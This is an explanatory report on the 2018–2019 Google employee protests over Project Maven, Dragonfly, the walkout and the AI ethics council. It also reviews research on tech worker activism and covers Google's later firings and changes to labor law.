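# Assessments of the Google Walkout's Legacy for Workers' Power over AI

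## The 2018 protests at Google and what they won

In 2018 Google employees repeatedly protested against management's decisions. They petitioned against a contract to supply the Pentagon with artificial intelligence (AI), refused to build a security feature for military customers, and wrote letters against a censored search engine for China. On November 1 about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google's offices over sexual harassment. In 2019 employees wrote another letter, opposing a member of the company's new AI ethics council. Researchers, organizers and journalists have argued ever since about whether such organizing can shape how companies build and sell AI.

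Much of the argument depends on what counts as winning. A protest can change a decision, and that change can last or management can undo it a few years later. Workers can also gain a standing say, meaning a right to take part in later decisions without protesting again. People often treat evidence for one of these outcomes as evidence for all of them. Google's staff changed several decisions in 2018 and 2019 but gained almost no standing say.

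### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone footage. Google joined it in September 2017 and told few of its staff. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had tried to conceal the deal behind a contractor, ECS Federal. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that most employees outside the cloud division learned of it only in February 2018. Diane Greene, who ran that division, told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but Google expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Greene later conceded that the $9 million figure was wrong.

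Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that the company cancel Maven immediately and adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology." Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed both demands in full.

The Washington Times (2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures on April 4. Firstpost reported that by the start of June, when Google gave way, more than 4,600 people had signed and at least 13 employees had resigned. Kowitt (2019), in *Inside Google's Civil War*, put the eventual total at nearly 5,000. The June figure is the relevant one for judging the outcome, and it represents a small minority of staff. Bloomberg estimated that 4,000 signatures amounted to roughly 5 percent of full-time employees.

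Besides collecting signatures, the organizers made sure that someone asked about Maven at every weekly all-staff meeting, kept a tally of resignations, and handed out stickers. A few employees declined to interview job candidates. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI, but they did not end the dispute. Outside the company, more than 700 academics signed their own letter.

On June 1 Greene told the cloud staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven," as Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Six days later Google published its AI Principles. These set out seven objectives, among them social benefit, safety and accountability to people, and four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

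- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

In the same document Google promised to go on working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

This was less than the signatories had asked for. Google did not cancel the contract, explaining that its cloud division "honors its contracts," and work continued toward the expiry date in March 2019. The new policy was also narrower than a ban on warfare technology. Google had always described Maven as non-offensive, so the weapons rule, read literally, might not have excluded it. Because Google had written the rule alone, it could withdraw it unilaterally, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back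 off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that it did so in February 2025.

Still, there is a good case for crediting the protest. Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to three people at the meeting cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Pichai later played down the pressure, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. But those people were also employees, and senior engineers had raised objections before most of the company had heard of Maven. As chief executive, Pichai also had good reason not to publicize that petitions work.

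In *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, Tarnoff argues that so few people could sway so large a company because skilled engineers cost a lot to hire and train and can easily find other jobs, so management fears bad morale even when nobody stops work. That is plausible, but the press and the academics were putting pressure on the company too, and no one can cleanly separate their effect from that of the staff.

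### The Group of Nine

Military customers also wanted Google to build an "air gap," which physically separates one customer's computers from everybody else's. It would have helped Google get the certificates needed to hold classified government data, which Amazon and Microsoft already had. Early in 2018, a group of influential engineers in the cloud division, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, refused to build it because they did not think Google should help the government wage war.

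The engineers demanded only that they not have to do this work, and they got at least part of what they wanted. One of Bloomberg's sources recalled that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, while another recalled only that the engineers had reduced its scope. Current and former employees described the refusal as a catalyst for the wider protest against Maven. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) count the refusal as part of that campaign and argue that Google did not want to alienate or bypass engineers of such standing.

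Google could have bypassed the nine engineers, since the air gap was not technically very difficult and other engineers could have built it. The nine won a delay, but Google eventually acquired an air gap. Palmer, in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, announced that an air-gapped version of Google's cloud could host Top Secret work for the Defense Department. SiliconANGLE reported the authorization in April 2024.

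The delay may have mattered while it lasted. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth more than $10 billion. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) includes the withdrawal in its survey of employee organizing. Google might have struggled to win the contract anyway because it lacked certain certificates, and it is hard to say how far the engineers were responsible for that.

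### Project Dragonfly

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. It would remove material on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest, and would return no results for blacklisted queries. The Intercept (2018) reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project.

Some leaders of the Maven protest helped write a new letter. It gathered more than 1,400 signatures within weeks of the revelation, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company's Secret, Censored Search Engine*. The signatories asked for an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees, ombudspeople whom staff would help select, and enough openness for each employee to make an ethical choice about what to work on. They also wanted Google to publish ethical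 assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air gap, but they did not ask it to cancel Dragonfly.

On November 27, Google employees (2018) joined the human rights organization Amnesty International in calling on Google to cancel its censored search engine for China. *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China* (Morris, 2018) reported that 36 people initially signed the public letter. Hundreds eventually signed, according to Tarnoff.

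Three weeks later the project was in serious trouble, according to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018). Members of Google's privacy team had objected to the use of real search queries from China for testing, and the company shut down the data system that the project's developers relied on and moved several groups of engineers to other work. In July 2019 a Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly and had no current plans for China. TechSpot (2019) reported that employees had spotted some 900 changes to Dragonfly's code after the project's supposed end, but Google dismissed this as inaccurate speculation.

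The staff letters deserve some credit here, but less than for Maven. Two people familiar with the project blamed its suspension on leaks and on the backlash inside and outside Google, according to a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Internal sources say googler uprising has killed Google's plans* (2018). The outside critics included six US senators from both parties, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch. The privacy team's complaint looks more like a department doing its job than a protest. Kowitt's account of Google's concessions, written the following May, doesn't include the ethics review with employees on it that staff demanded in August.

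### The walkout of November 1, 2018

The walkout was about sexual harassment and unequal treatment at work, not AI. In late October the New York Times reported that Google gave Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, a $90 million exit package despite finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin disputed parts of the report. A week later, some 20,000 people in 50 cities walked out.

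According to an article in The Conversation, the organizers had expected about 1,500 people, more than seven in ten employees did not take part, and those who did returned within hours with nothing resolved. The share who took part is even smaller when contractors are counted, as they should be, since the organizers included them in the demands. Tarnoff cites internal figures, which the New York Times reported in March 2019, of 102,000 full-time employees and 121,000 temps, vendors and contractors. Turnout was about 9 percent of this combined workforce.

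Accounts of the demands differ slightly. The list below combines The Conversation's list with further items from the Los Angeles Times' one-year retrospective, *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists*.

| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration | Google ended it for full-time employees, in two steps |
| Let staff bring a colleague to meetings with human resources | Google agreed, but each colleague could do this only twice a year and could not ask questions |
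| Create a clear, uniform, global process for reporting sexual misconduct | Google revised its reporting channels |
| Publish a report on sexual harassment at the company | Google said only that it had become more open about investigations |
| Commit to ending inequality in pay and opportunity | Unmet in May 2019, by Kowitt's count |
| Have the chief diversity officer report directly to the chief executive | Unmet in May 2019, by the same count |
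| Put an employee representative on the board | Google refused |

The clear win was on forced arbitration, which requires employees to settle disputes with the company privately instead of in court. Google at first made arbitration optional only in cases of sexual misconduct. Two employees, Tanuja Gupta and Vicki Tardif, thought this was far too little and formed a group that ran phone banks and lobbied Congress, in their own time, for a federal ban. In February 2019, days before Gupta was due to help members of Congress introduce a bill, Google dropped the requirement for all full-time employees. Belfield writes that the walkout "contributed to" this result, which seems accurate, since the larger concession followed three more months of organizing.

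A year after the walkout, the Los Angeles Times judged that most of the demands remained unmet but that the protest had given rise to a network of worker-led movements. Contract workers at Google's Pittsburgh office had voted to unionize. At the video game company Riot Games, 200 employees had walked out over arbitration, and one organizer there said that Google's example had helped them choose a walkout as their form of protest. But the article also reported that Google's parent company had posted record revenue and profit since the walkout and that its workforce had grown by more than 18,000 in a year, which suggests that the unrest had not driven talent away, as management may have feared it would.

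The walkout was a protest about harassment, but it keeps turning up in debates on AI, partly because people who had opposed Maven and Dragonfly also ran the walkout. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and had cofounded the AI Now Institute, took part in the resistance to both projects before she helped organize the walkout. According to Unicorn Riot's *Tech Workers Rise Up*, Tardif told a forum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the organizers had also activated groups of employees who first came together over the two projects.

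The demand for a seat on the board matters more than either of these links. A director has a voice in running the company on any subject, from harassment policy to military contracts. One seat would not have let employees block anything, but it would have let them take part in board discussions without relying on a leak or a petition. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who had spent years taking employees' concerns to executives, called Google's refusal to grant the seat the biggest disappointment of its response, and quit soon afterward.

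### The AI ethics council

The last of these episodes was a brief dispute over Google's AI ethics council, to which the company had appointed the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees published an open letter against the appointment, and Google disbanded the entire council in April 2019. Kowitt doesn't say how many people signed the letter but counts the result among the activists' successes, and the sequence of events supports that.

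It was an odd success, though, because the employees had objected to one member and the company abolished the whole body. This did not bring Google closer to the ethics review with rank-and-file members that staff had requested the previous August. Whittaker said the company then told her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against her.

### Stopping a project and having a say

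Two of the employees who circulated the Dragonfly letter wrote in the accompanying email that staff organizing against "the latest dubious project" could not be the only safeguard against unethical decisions. They called this approach "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole," BuzzFeed News reported, and added that it assumes employees know about a project to begin with.

To stop each new project, employees have to find out about it, often from the press, gather signatures while the work goes on, and keep up the pressure until management gives in. News of Dragonfly broke two months after the victory over Maven, and the second campaign inherited some experienced organizers and mailing lists but no new rights. Management kept the power to decide throughout and could later reverse its decisions, as it did with the air gap.

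When workers have a standing say, management must inform them before it decides, must include their representatives in the decision, and cannot cancel the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. This doesn't guarantee the outcome protesters want, because other directors can outvote an employee representative and staff may disagree with each other. Some Google employees, for example, supported a return to China. But the arrangement covers projects that nobody has yet leaked. Google's staff asked for something of this kind twice in 2018, first for places on an ethics review in August and then for a seat on the board in November, but got neither.

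## What studies of tech worker protest have found

The events at Google in 2018 and 2019 may not be typical of other companies. Researchers have looked for wider patterns by compiling records of hundreds of protests across the technology industry. Most of these researchers start from the same database, so its rules for which protests to include affect much of what they report.

### The Collective Action in Tech archive

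Collective Action in Tech (CAIT) does both organizing and research, and its members want to build a "counter-power" to the tech and AI industry. JS Tan, who conceived its archive of protests, had earlier helped organize workers at Microsoft, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022). So the people who compile the data want the movement to succeed, although they have also published findings unfavorable to it.

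The sociologist Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) give the fullest account of the method in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*. They searched a news database, NexisUni, for articles about the computing industry that had a word such as "protest," "petition," "strike" or "boycott" within 25 words of one such as "employee" or "contract." They add events they hear about from organizers, labor reporters and Google Alerts, and members of the public can submit others.

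The archive includes only collective events, in which at least two employees see themselves as a group with a shared cause. The cause must matter to people with no job or money at stake in the company, and the group must have presented it to other colleagues or the public. Its members must also be tech workers, defined as anyone who works in the industry or did so within the past year, including gig workers, the staff of online retailers, academics who study technology, and students about to enter the field. The definition excludes the video game industry, and therefore the walkout at Riot Games, where an organizer cited Google's example.

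The search covered only the English-language press, and 72 percent of the actions recorded through 2020 took place in the United States, in Canada or online. Seven American companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Lyft, Microsoft and Uber) accounted for 58 percent. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan invited public contributions partly to correct this, but only about 5 percent of the entries came from the public.

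The archive also leans toward office workers. When it held 500 entries, Boag and colleagues found 1.7 tagged "white collar" for every one tagged "blue collar". About half of the white-collar entries were also tagged "ethics", compared with 8.6 percent of the blue-collar ones. A study that selects entries by the "ethics" tag, as theirs did, will therefore mostly cover professionals.

Because the archive relies on press reports, it is also likely to miss cases where staff raise a concern and management quietly accepts it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge that internal channels sometimes work as intended, but the archive mostly contains disputes that those channels failed to settle.

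### How a complaint becomes a protest

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan identified 25 actions that involved AI among the more than 300 in the archive from 2010 to 2020. They used these to build a model of how workplaces deal with harm from AI systems. They define harm as damage that a system does to people even when it works reliably. Reasonable people can disagree about whether such damage has occurred and who should deal with it, so these cases turn into disputes.

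The model has three groups: managers, AI workers and AI ethicists. AI workers include "designers," who build the systems, and "trainers," who supply or label data or, like delivery drivers, have their work controlled by an algorithm. Ethicists study the harm the systems may do. A company gains legitimacy by employing them but still oversees their work.

First, someone identifies a harm. A worker may notice it on the job, or an ethicist may find it in an audit. This can happen before any damage is done, as when Microsoft employees asked their company not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract. It can also take years. In 2020, British Uber drivers went to court in the Netherlands over more than 1,000 firings by algorithm, some two years old, after the company failed to recognize the problem in individual complaints.

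Nedzhvetskaya and Tan call the next step the governance decision. Management decides whether an existing rule covers the harm and how to treat it, perhaps after consulting the ethicists. Conflict is likely at this step if admitting the harm would threaten a profitable product. Ten of the 25 actions opposed specific corporate contracts.

The last step is the response. If everyone agrees, the ethicists prescribe a remedy and the workers carry it out, for example by relabeling data or changing the product. If they disagree, workers may contest either of the earlier steps through whistleblowing or collective action. An ethicist whom management overrules then has to protest as a worker, like any other employee.

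In the case of Maven, engineers and then thousands of other employees identified the harm, which was that their work might help the military kill people. Management had already made a governance decision by signing the contract, and Google had not yet published any AI rules that staff could appeal to. Employees responded with the petition and the Group of Nine's refusal. Management then returned to the second step, governance, and wrote the AI Principles to guide later decisions.

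But managers still applied that framework. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warn that written principles don't solve the problem of oversight unless the organization changes too. Their model ends at the response, but whoever controls the governance decision can change it later, as Google did when it dropped its weapons pledge.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also classify the grounds on which workers claim a say. The last column below shows how many entries in their list rest on each ground. Some entries rest on more than one, so the figures total more than 25.

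| Ground | What workers argue | Example | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjection | The system harms us | Uber drivers' lawsuit over firing by algorithm | 11 |
| Control over the product of one's labor | We should have a say in how others use what we make | Microsoft employees' letter against bidding for JEDI | 15 |
| Close knowledge of the system | We can see problems that others can't | Ethical guidelines for academics who hire workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 8 |

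All seven entries for Google are about control over the product of labor, and none are about subjection. An employer can answer a claim to control by saying that it owns what its staff make. A complaint about subjection, such as delivery drivers saying that an app sends them the wrong way down a one-way street, is harder to dismiss, but drivers usually have less standing in the company than software engineers.

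### Why the walkout is not on the list

The 25 AI actions include the Maven letter, the Group of Nine's refusal and the 2019 letter about the ethics council. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan selected only actions that directly mention or involve AI, so they left out the walkout. They mention it only in a footnote, as a case in which the press identified a harm and workers then acted on it. They also left out both Dragonfly letters, which is more debatable.

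These 25 cases therefore can't support the claim that the walkout gave workers power over AI. That claim would need evidence of an indirect effect, for example that the walkout brought together people who later organized over AI, or that it led to unions.

The number of rows in the list is also a poor measure of the scale of protest, since one row covers the refusal by nine engineers and another covers some 45 strikes by food delivery drivers across China in 2019.

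### Letters, strikes and the cost of giving in

Boag and colleagues took the 139 archive entries through 2021 tagged "ethics" and split those that described more than one action, which gave them 150 actions. They sorted these using the scholar Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent protest. Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150, just under half, although Boag and colleagues call them the majority. The rest included 13 assemblies, 11 protest strikes and 9 new institutions such as unions. Letters are even more common in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's list, where 19 of the 25 AI actions involved an open letter.

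In Progressive International's *2020* (2021), a review of the year 2020, Tan, Nedzhvetskaya and Harry Halpin wrote that tech workers' letters were good at raising awareness but that there was "little evidence" that companies consistently met their demands.

Boag and colleagues use a rule from the labor organizer and scholar Jane McAlevey to explain the problem: "High concession costs require high power." The more an employer would lose by giving in, the more disruption workers must be able to threaten. In McAlevey's examples, a vocal minority could win a campaign for janitors because their demands would cost the employer little, while hospital nurses who want a limit on patients per nurse may have to strike. McAlevey also distinguishes mobilizing, which gathers people who already agree, from organizing, which wins over people who don't. A union that wants a costly concession has to organize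 until a large majority is ready to act.

Tech workers have rarely come close to a majority strike, and Boag and colleagues found none in the archive they studied. They put turnout at the Google walkout at over 25 percent of the workforce, a figure that must exclude contractors and is still well short of a majority. They note that some early campaigns, especially in 2017 and 2018, succeeded with 1 to 3 percent of workers taking part, but argue that companies have since learned to wait out letters and bad press.

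McAlevey allows an exception when a few workers hold a critical position. At one pork factory, the workers who unloaded the hogs could stop the whole production line. Boag and colleagues suggest the Group of Nine as the closest case in tech, but the comparison is loose because the nine were replaceable.

The rule fits what happened at Google in 2018 and 2019 fairly well. Management gave in on Maven and forced arbitration but refused to give employees a seat on the board. The rule is hard to test, though, because outsiders seldom know what a concession would cost a company. If they infer a high cost from the company's refusal, the rule can't be proved wrong.

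Another problem is that Boag and colleagues chose successful campaigns for the three they describe in detail. These were the campaign against Maven, the campaign against selling facial recognition to the police, and a 2016 pledge by 2,843 tech workers not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States. The pledge asked companies to refuse something the government had not yet ordered, which made it a very easy concession.

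To learn why campaigns succeed, researchers also need to study failures that used the same methods. Boag and colleagues mention one at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. In 2019 hundreds of GitHub employees signed an open letter against the company's contract with US immigration enforcement, and more than 700 outside developers signed another in support. The campaign looks much like the one against Maven, which also had a staff petition and a letter from academics, but GitHub did not drop the contract.

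### A peak in the late 2010s, then a fall

CAIT recorded 119 actions worldwide in 2020, up from 114 in 2019. Its compilers cautioned in Progressive International that growth might have stalled, or that press coverage of the movement might have peaked. In 2020, 47 percent of New York Times stories mentioned the pandemic, which left less room for other news. White-collar actions fell sharply that year, but an increase in protests by gig, contract and blue-collar workers offset the decline.

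Collective Action in Tech reported 69 actions in the United States for 2021. That number can't be compared with the 119, which includes other countries, but Collective Action in Tech found that US actions had fallen from a high in 2019. This time non-office workers accounted for the fall, while office workers organized at a higher rate than the year before. Actions at smaller companies outnumbered those at the five largest for the first time in recent years.

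Tan and Nedzhvetskaya told MIT Technology Review that workers had moved from writing open letters, which is fairly quick, to building unions, which is slow. A record 12 new tech unions formed in 2021, which supports this, and a year spent on a union drive may produce only one or two entries in the archive. But Tan said that most of the new unions were at smaller firms, where there are fewer barriers, so the shift does less to explain why activism dropped off at the largest firms.

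Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, examined the trend with a separate search of US newspapers up to March 2025, which returned 11,859 articles about staff at Google and Microsoft. Screening by title left 1,201, and a full reading left 154, which together reported 153 actions. Unlike CAIT, Abdalla included people who acted alone, such as by resigning or leaking documents. Anonymous leaks and quieter internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16 percent. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status, at 28 percent. Pro-Palestinian and antiwar protests together made up 14 percent.

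Reported actions at the two companies peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Abdalla suggests that companies may have cracked down on protesters or that newspapers may have chosen to report fewer protests, and says the data can't be corrected for the second possibility. Tan told Blanc (2026), in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, that employers began taking a harder line in about 2022, when interest rates rose and executives reacted against unrest among their staff. That would explain why protest stayed low, but not why it began to fall earlier.

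Abdalla finds it somewhat reassuring that CAIT's data show a similar trend. This support is weaker than it looks because both datasets depend on press coverage. If editors lost interest in tech workers, both would show a decline even if the workers were as active as ever. The two sets of actions overlap by only about 40 percent, partly because their inclusion rules differ, but the low overlap also suggests that each search missed many actions.

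Abdalla also writes that successes have become rarer. That may well be right, but the count doesn't show it, because it covers the type and cause of each action and not its outcome. Abdalla argues that a more confrontational minority, or "radical flank," could make moderate activists' demands look reasonable by comparison. Abdalla acknowledges, however, that the evidence is mixed and that such a group could bring repression or discredit the whole movement.

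### From social causes to unions

Totals also don't show changes in what people protest about. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, distinguished social activism at work from labor activism over "bread-and-butter" issues. Using regression, a statistical method for estimating how one thing varies with another, they found that social activism made labor activism at the same company more likely six months to a year later.

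Tan and colleagues found that tech workers took up wider social causes first and organized over their own working conditions later. Their explanation is that many tech workers want their work to benefit society and protest when they think it does not. Protesting together creates solidarity but also brings workers into conflict with management, and that conflict leads to labor organizing.

Emily Mazo, who co-wrote the study, gave dates for this in an interview for Bansal (2026), *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*. From about 2014 to 2019, workers mostly organized over discrimination and outside issues such as immigration policy and government contracts. Most met with retaliation or silence and concluded that they and their bosses had different goals. From 2019 to 2022, they turned to salary transparency projects, demands to reinstate fired colleagues, and unions.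 Mazo says another wave is now under way among workers who feel much less secure. The CAIT data Abdalla plotted stop in 2023, and Abdalla's own search ended in March 2025, so neither can show how large this wave is.

The order of events at Google roughly matches this account. Contract workers in Pittsburgh held a union vote within a year of the walkout, and employees launched the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021. But the Pittsburgh workers were employed by a contractor, HCL Technologies, and the Alphabet union formed more than two years after the walkout, well outside the window that Tan and colleagues identified.

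The finding could also mean that as conditions at a company get worse, its staff protest first about its contracts and then about their own treatment, without the first protest causing the second. Still, this is the best evidence for an indirect legacy of the walkout. A union is a lasting organization, so a protest that leads to one does more than change a single decision. It is unclear how often protests lead to unions. According to an opinion piece in IPS Journal, only 1.3 percent of workers in US professional and technical services belong to one.

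### Counting protests and measuring their effects

The archive lists actions separately, but workers win or lose campaigns, which may include many actions over several years. Boag and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to judge how effective any one action was. Some entries omit the number of participants, and a company may reverse a concession long after the protest that won it enters the archive.

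A database entry can't show why a company did something that protesters wanted. In June 2020, 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that Microsoft ignored this demand but banned the use of its facial recognition software the following month. Boag and colleagues describe a broader retreat from facial recognition by Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They attribute it to years of academic research and civil rights campaigning, as well as employee letters and the mass protests over the murder of George Floyd. The Microsoft employees' request may have contributed to the ban, but the archive doesn't show how much.

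In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) traced 43 cases in which workers, members of the public or other groups challenged an AI system, from the first demand through the institution's response to the outcome. One was the campaign by Google employees against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. They found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. Institutions avoided accountability through strategic concessions and delay, among other tactics, so even a concession may not be a victory. They advise campaigners to treat getting a promise carried out as a separate stage that needs its own pressure.

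Pi and colleagues can't say how often protest works, because they chose well-documented, high-impact cases. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to list campaigns before they knew how each one ended and follow them for a long time. Google kept its pledge on weapons for more than six years before dropping it, so a study that stopped after five would have recorded a lasting win.

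## How Google's response and corporate control of research weakened dissent

The number of reported protests at Google fell after the late 2010s. One explanation is that the company learned from the 2018 protests and made dissent harder by retaliating against workers, firing some, hiring anti-union consultants and closing internal forums. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organize the walkout, argues more broadly that a few companies control the data and computers that AI research needs, so even critics outside those companies depend on them.

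### Whittaker and Stapleton

In April 2019 Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, another leader of the walkout, posted an internal letter accusing Google of retaliating against them. Whittaker's complaint concerned her AI ethics work. Stapleton, who worked in marketing at YouTube, said managers had told her they would demote her. The two then led a town hall on retaliation, which roughly 10,000 colleagues watched live or on video, according to an internal post described in *Google Employees Call for ‘May 1 Day of Action’* (Kowitt, 2019). In the post, employees also urged colleagues to refuse to interview job candidates and demanded an open investigation of the human resources department.

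Google replied that it prohibited retaliation and investigated every allegation. Outsiders can't easily tell whose account is right, but two of the walkout's best-known leaders left within nine months of it, Stapleton that June and Whittaker in July.

### The firings of 2019

On November 25, 2019, Google fired four engineers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. They said they were fired for organizing, including opposing Google's work with US Customs and Border Protection. According to Fortune (2019), Google said they had committed "clear and repeated violations" of data security policies by opening documents outside the scope of their jobs.

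Both accounts could be partly true. According to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*, three of the four engineers had found signs in internal documents that Google planned to sign contracts with the border agency. Company policy barred staff from searching for certain "need to know" documents. Duke argued that the case depended on whether Google enforced this neutral-looking policy selectively against protesters. The policy also matters for later campaigns, because employees can't oppose a project they don't know about, and under the policy they can be fired for looking for one.

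Google fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, soon afterward. The company had hired IRI Consultants, a firm that advises employers on keeping unions out. Spiers had written a pop-up message reminding colleagues who visited IRI's website of their right to act together. Google said she had abused her access to internal tools, according to KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*.

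In 2020 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labor law at most private companies, issued a complaint over two of the five firings. A complaint is an accusation that a judge then hears. The agency at first dismissed the other three engineers' claims but revived them after President Biden replaced its general counsel. The trial began in August 2021. Dave and Love reported for Reuters that Google denied wrongdoing there and argued that employees had no right to dictate whom it does business with.

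The trial produced the best evidence that Google had a deliberate plan. A judge ordered the company to hand over 1,507 documents about its work with IRI, which described Project Vivian, a campaign against unionization that ran from 2018 to 2020. Google's director of employment law called it an effort "to engage employees more positively and convince them that unions suck." The files included training for managers on campaigning against a union. A Google attorney had also proposed finding "a respected voice" to publish an article against unions in tech, and IRI drafted one. This evidence is hard to dismiss because it comes from Google's own files, but it concerns unions and doesn't show that management set out to stop protests about AI.

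No judge ruled on the firings. Berland settled separately in 2021. The other four and two colleagues settled in March 2022, and the judge dismissed the case. None of the four got their jobs back, and the documents stayed private. Their attorney told Reuters the workers were emotionally exhausted. Spiers, who had spent two years seeking reinstatement, told Vice there was "no real recourse."

The law gives a company little reason to fear losing such a case. The board can order the company to rehire a worker with back pay, but Fortune (2021) notes that the board can't impose punitive damages and that appeals can take years. By then the campaign the worker was organizing is probably over.

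### The sit-ins of 2024

In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices to protest Project Nimbus, an Israeli government contract that Google shares with Amazon. Google called the police, who arrested several protesters, and then fired about 50 people. The company said those fired had disrupted its offices and kept colleagues from working. Organizers said some of them had only been watching.

Google never fired people on this scale over the petition against Maven. The company may have become less tolerant, but the protesters had also gone from signing a letter to occupying an office. An occupation is much more disruptive, and many employers would treat it differently from a petition.

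The wider dispute is still in court. In July 2026, a judge let part of a retaliation lawsuit against Google go forward and dismissed the rest, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026).

### Which protests US labor law protects

Federal law protects a wide range of collective action to improve working conditions, with or without a union, as Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* explains. The 2018 walkout fits this description well because it concerned harassment, pay and forced arbitration, which are all working conditions. An objection to how a customer uses the product fits much less well, because employees have to connect the customer's conduct to their own jobs to claim protection.

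In a recent case, Microsoft fired two workers who had organized a protest at its headquarters over the war in Gaza. An NLRB attorney concluded that the firings were lawful because the protest lacked a clear enough tie to their work, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. The attorney's memo is advice, not a ruling by the board, but experts quoted in Law360's *Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections For Political Protest* said it illustrated the difficulty facing workers who take up social and political causes.

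Workers can also lose protection because of how they protest. In 2026 the board's Republican majority scrapped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported. The board also dropped its case over engineers SpaceX had fired after they wrote a critical letter, and it ceded oversight of the company to another agency, which applies a law without equivalent protections.

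The law therefore protects Google's staff more clearly when they protest about their own treatment than when they try to change which AI systems the company builds or who buys them. The case over the 2019 firings might have clarified how far the law covers protests about customers, but the settlement ended the case before it could.

### Fewer places to talk

In 2018 organizers relied on internal mailing lists to reach colleagues they had never met. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune in May 2026 that Google had since shut down many of these lists and its internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

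Laura Nolan resigned before most of these changes, so she probably learned of them from others. Companies also retire old software for many reasons. But some evidence supports her account. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, told Fortune that some colleagues didn't know about the 2026 open letter against Google's Pentagon agreement. Workers elsewhere have described similar measures. In *The Future of Tech Labor*, an interview study by Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), one organizer recalled that their employer shut down its Slack messaging system for several weeks after learning of union activity.

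Disputes over what Google's staff could say began before 2018. Albergotti (2023), in *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism*, traces one lawsuit to 2016, after Google-owned Nest fired a worker for criticizing its management on Facebook. Google may have become stricter after Maven, but its staff were not completely free to speak before then.

### "The Steep Cost of Capture"

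Whittaker published her essay on the industry's hold over AI research two years after leaving Google. "Capture" is her word for this hold. The argument of Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, has four steps:

1. The celebrated AI advances of the 2010s came mainly from more data and computing power, and not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs.
2. A handful of large tech companies hold those resources.
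3. Researchers who want to work on modern AI therefore depend on these companies.
4. The companies can use this dependence to shape what the public knows about AI, and to silence or sideline critics.

The history of AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system, gives some support to the first step. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, recount how graduate students at a university used graphics chips to beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors. The students expected to improve their results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets, but their clever use of hardware was also an advance in itself. The episode shows that scale matters, but researchers didn't need a tech giant's resources until later, when scale became expensive.

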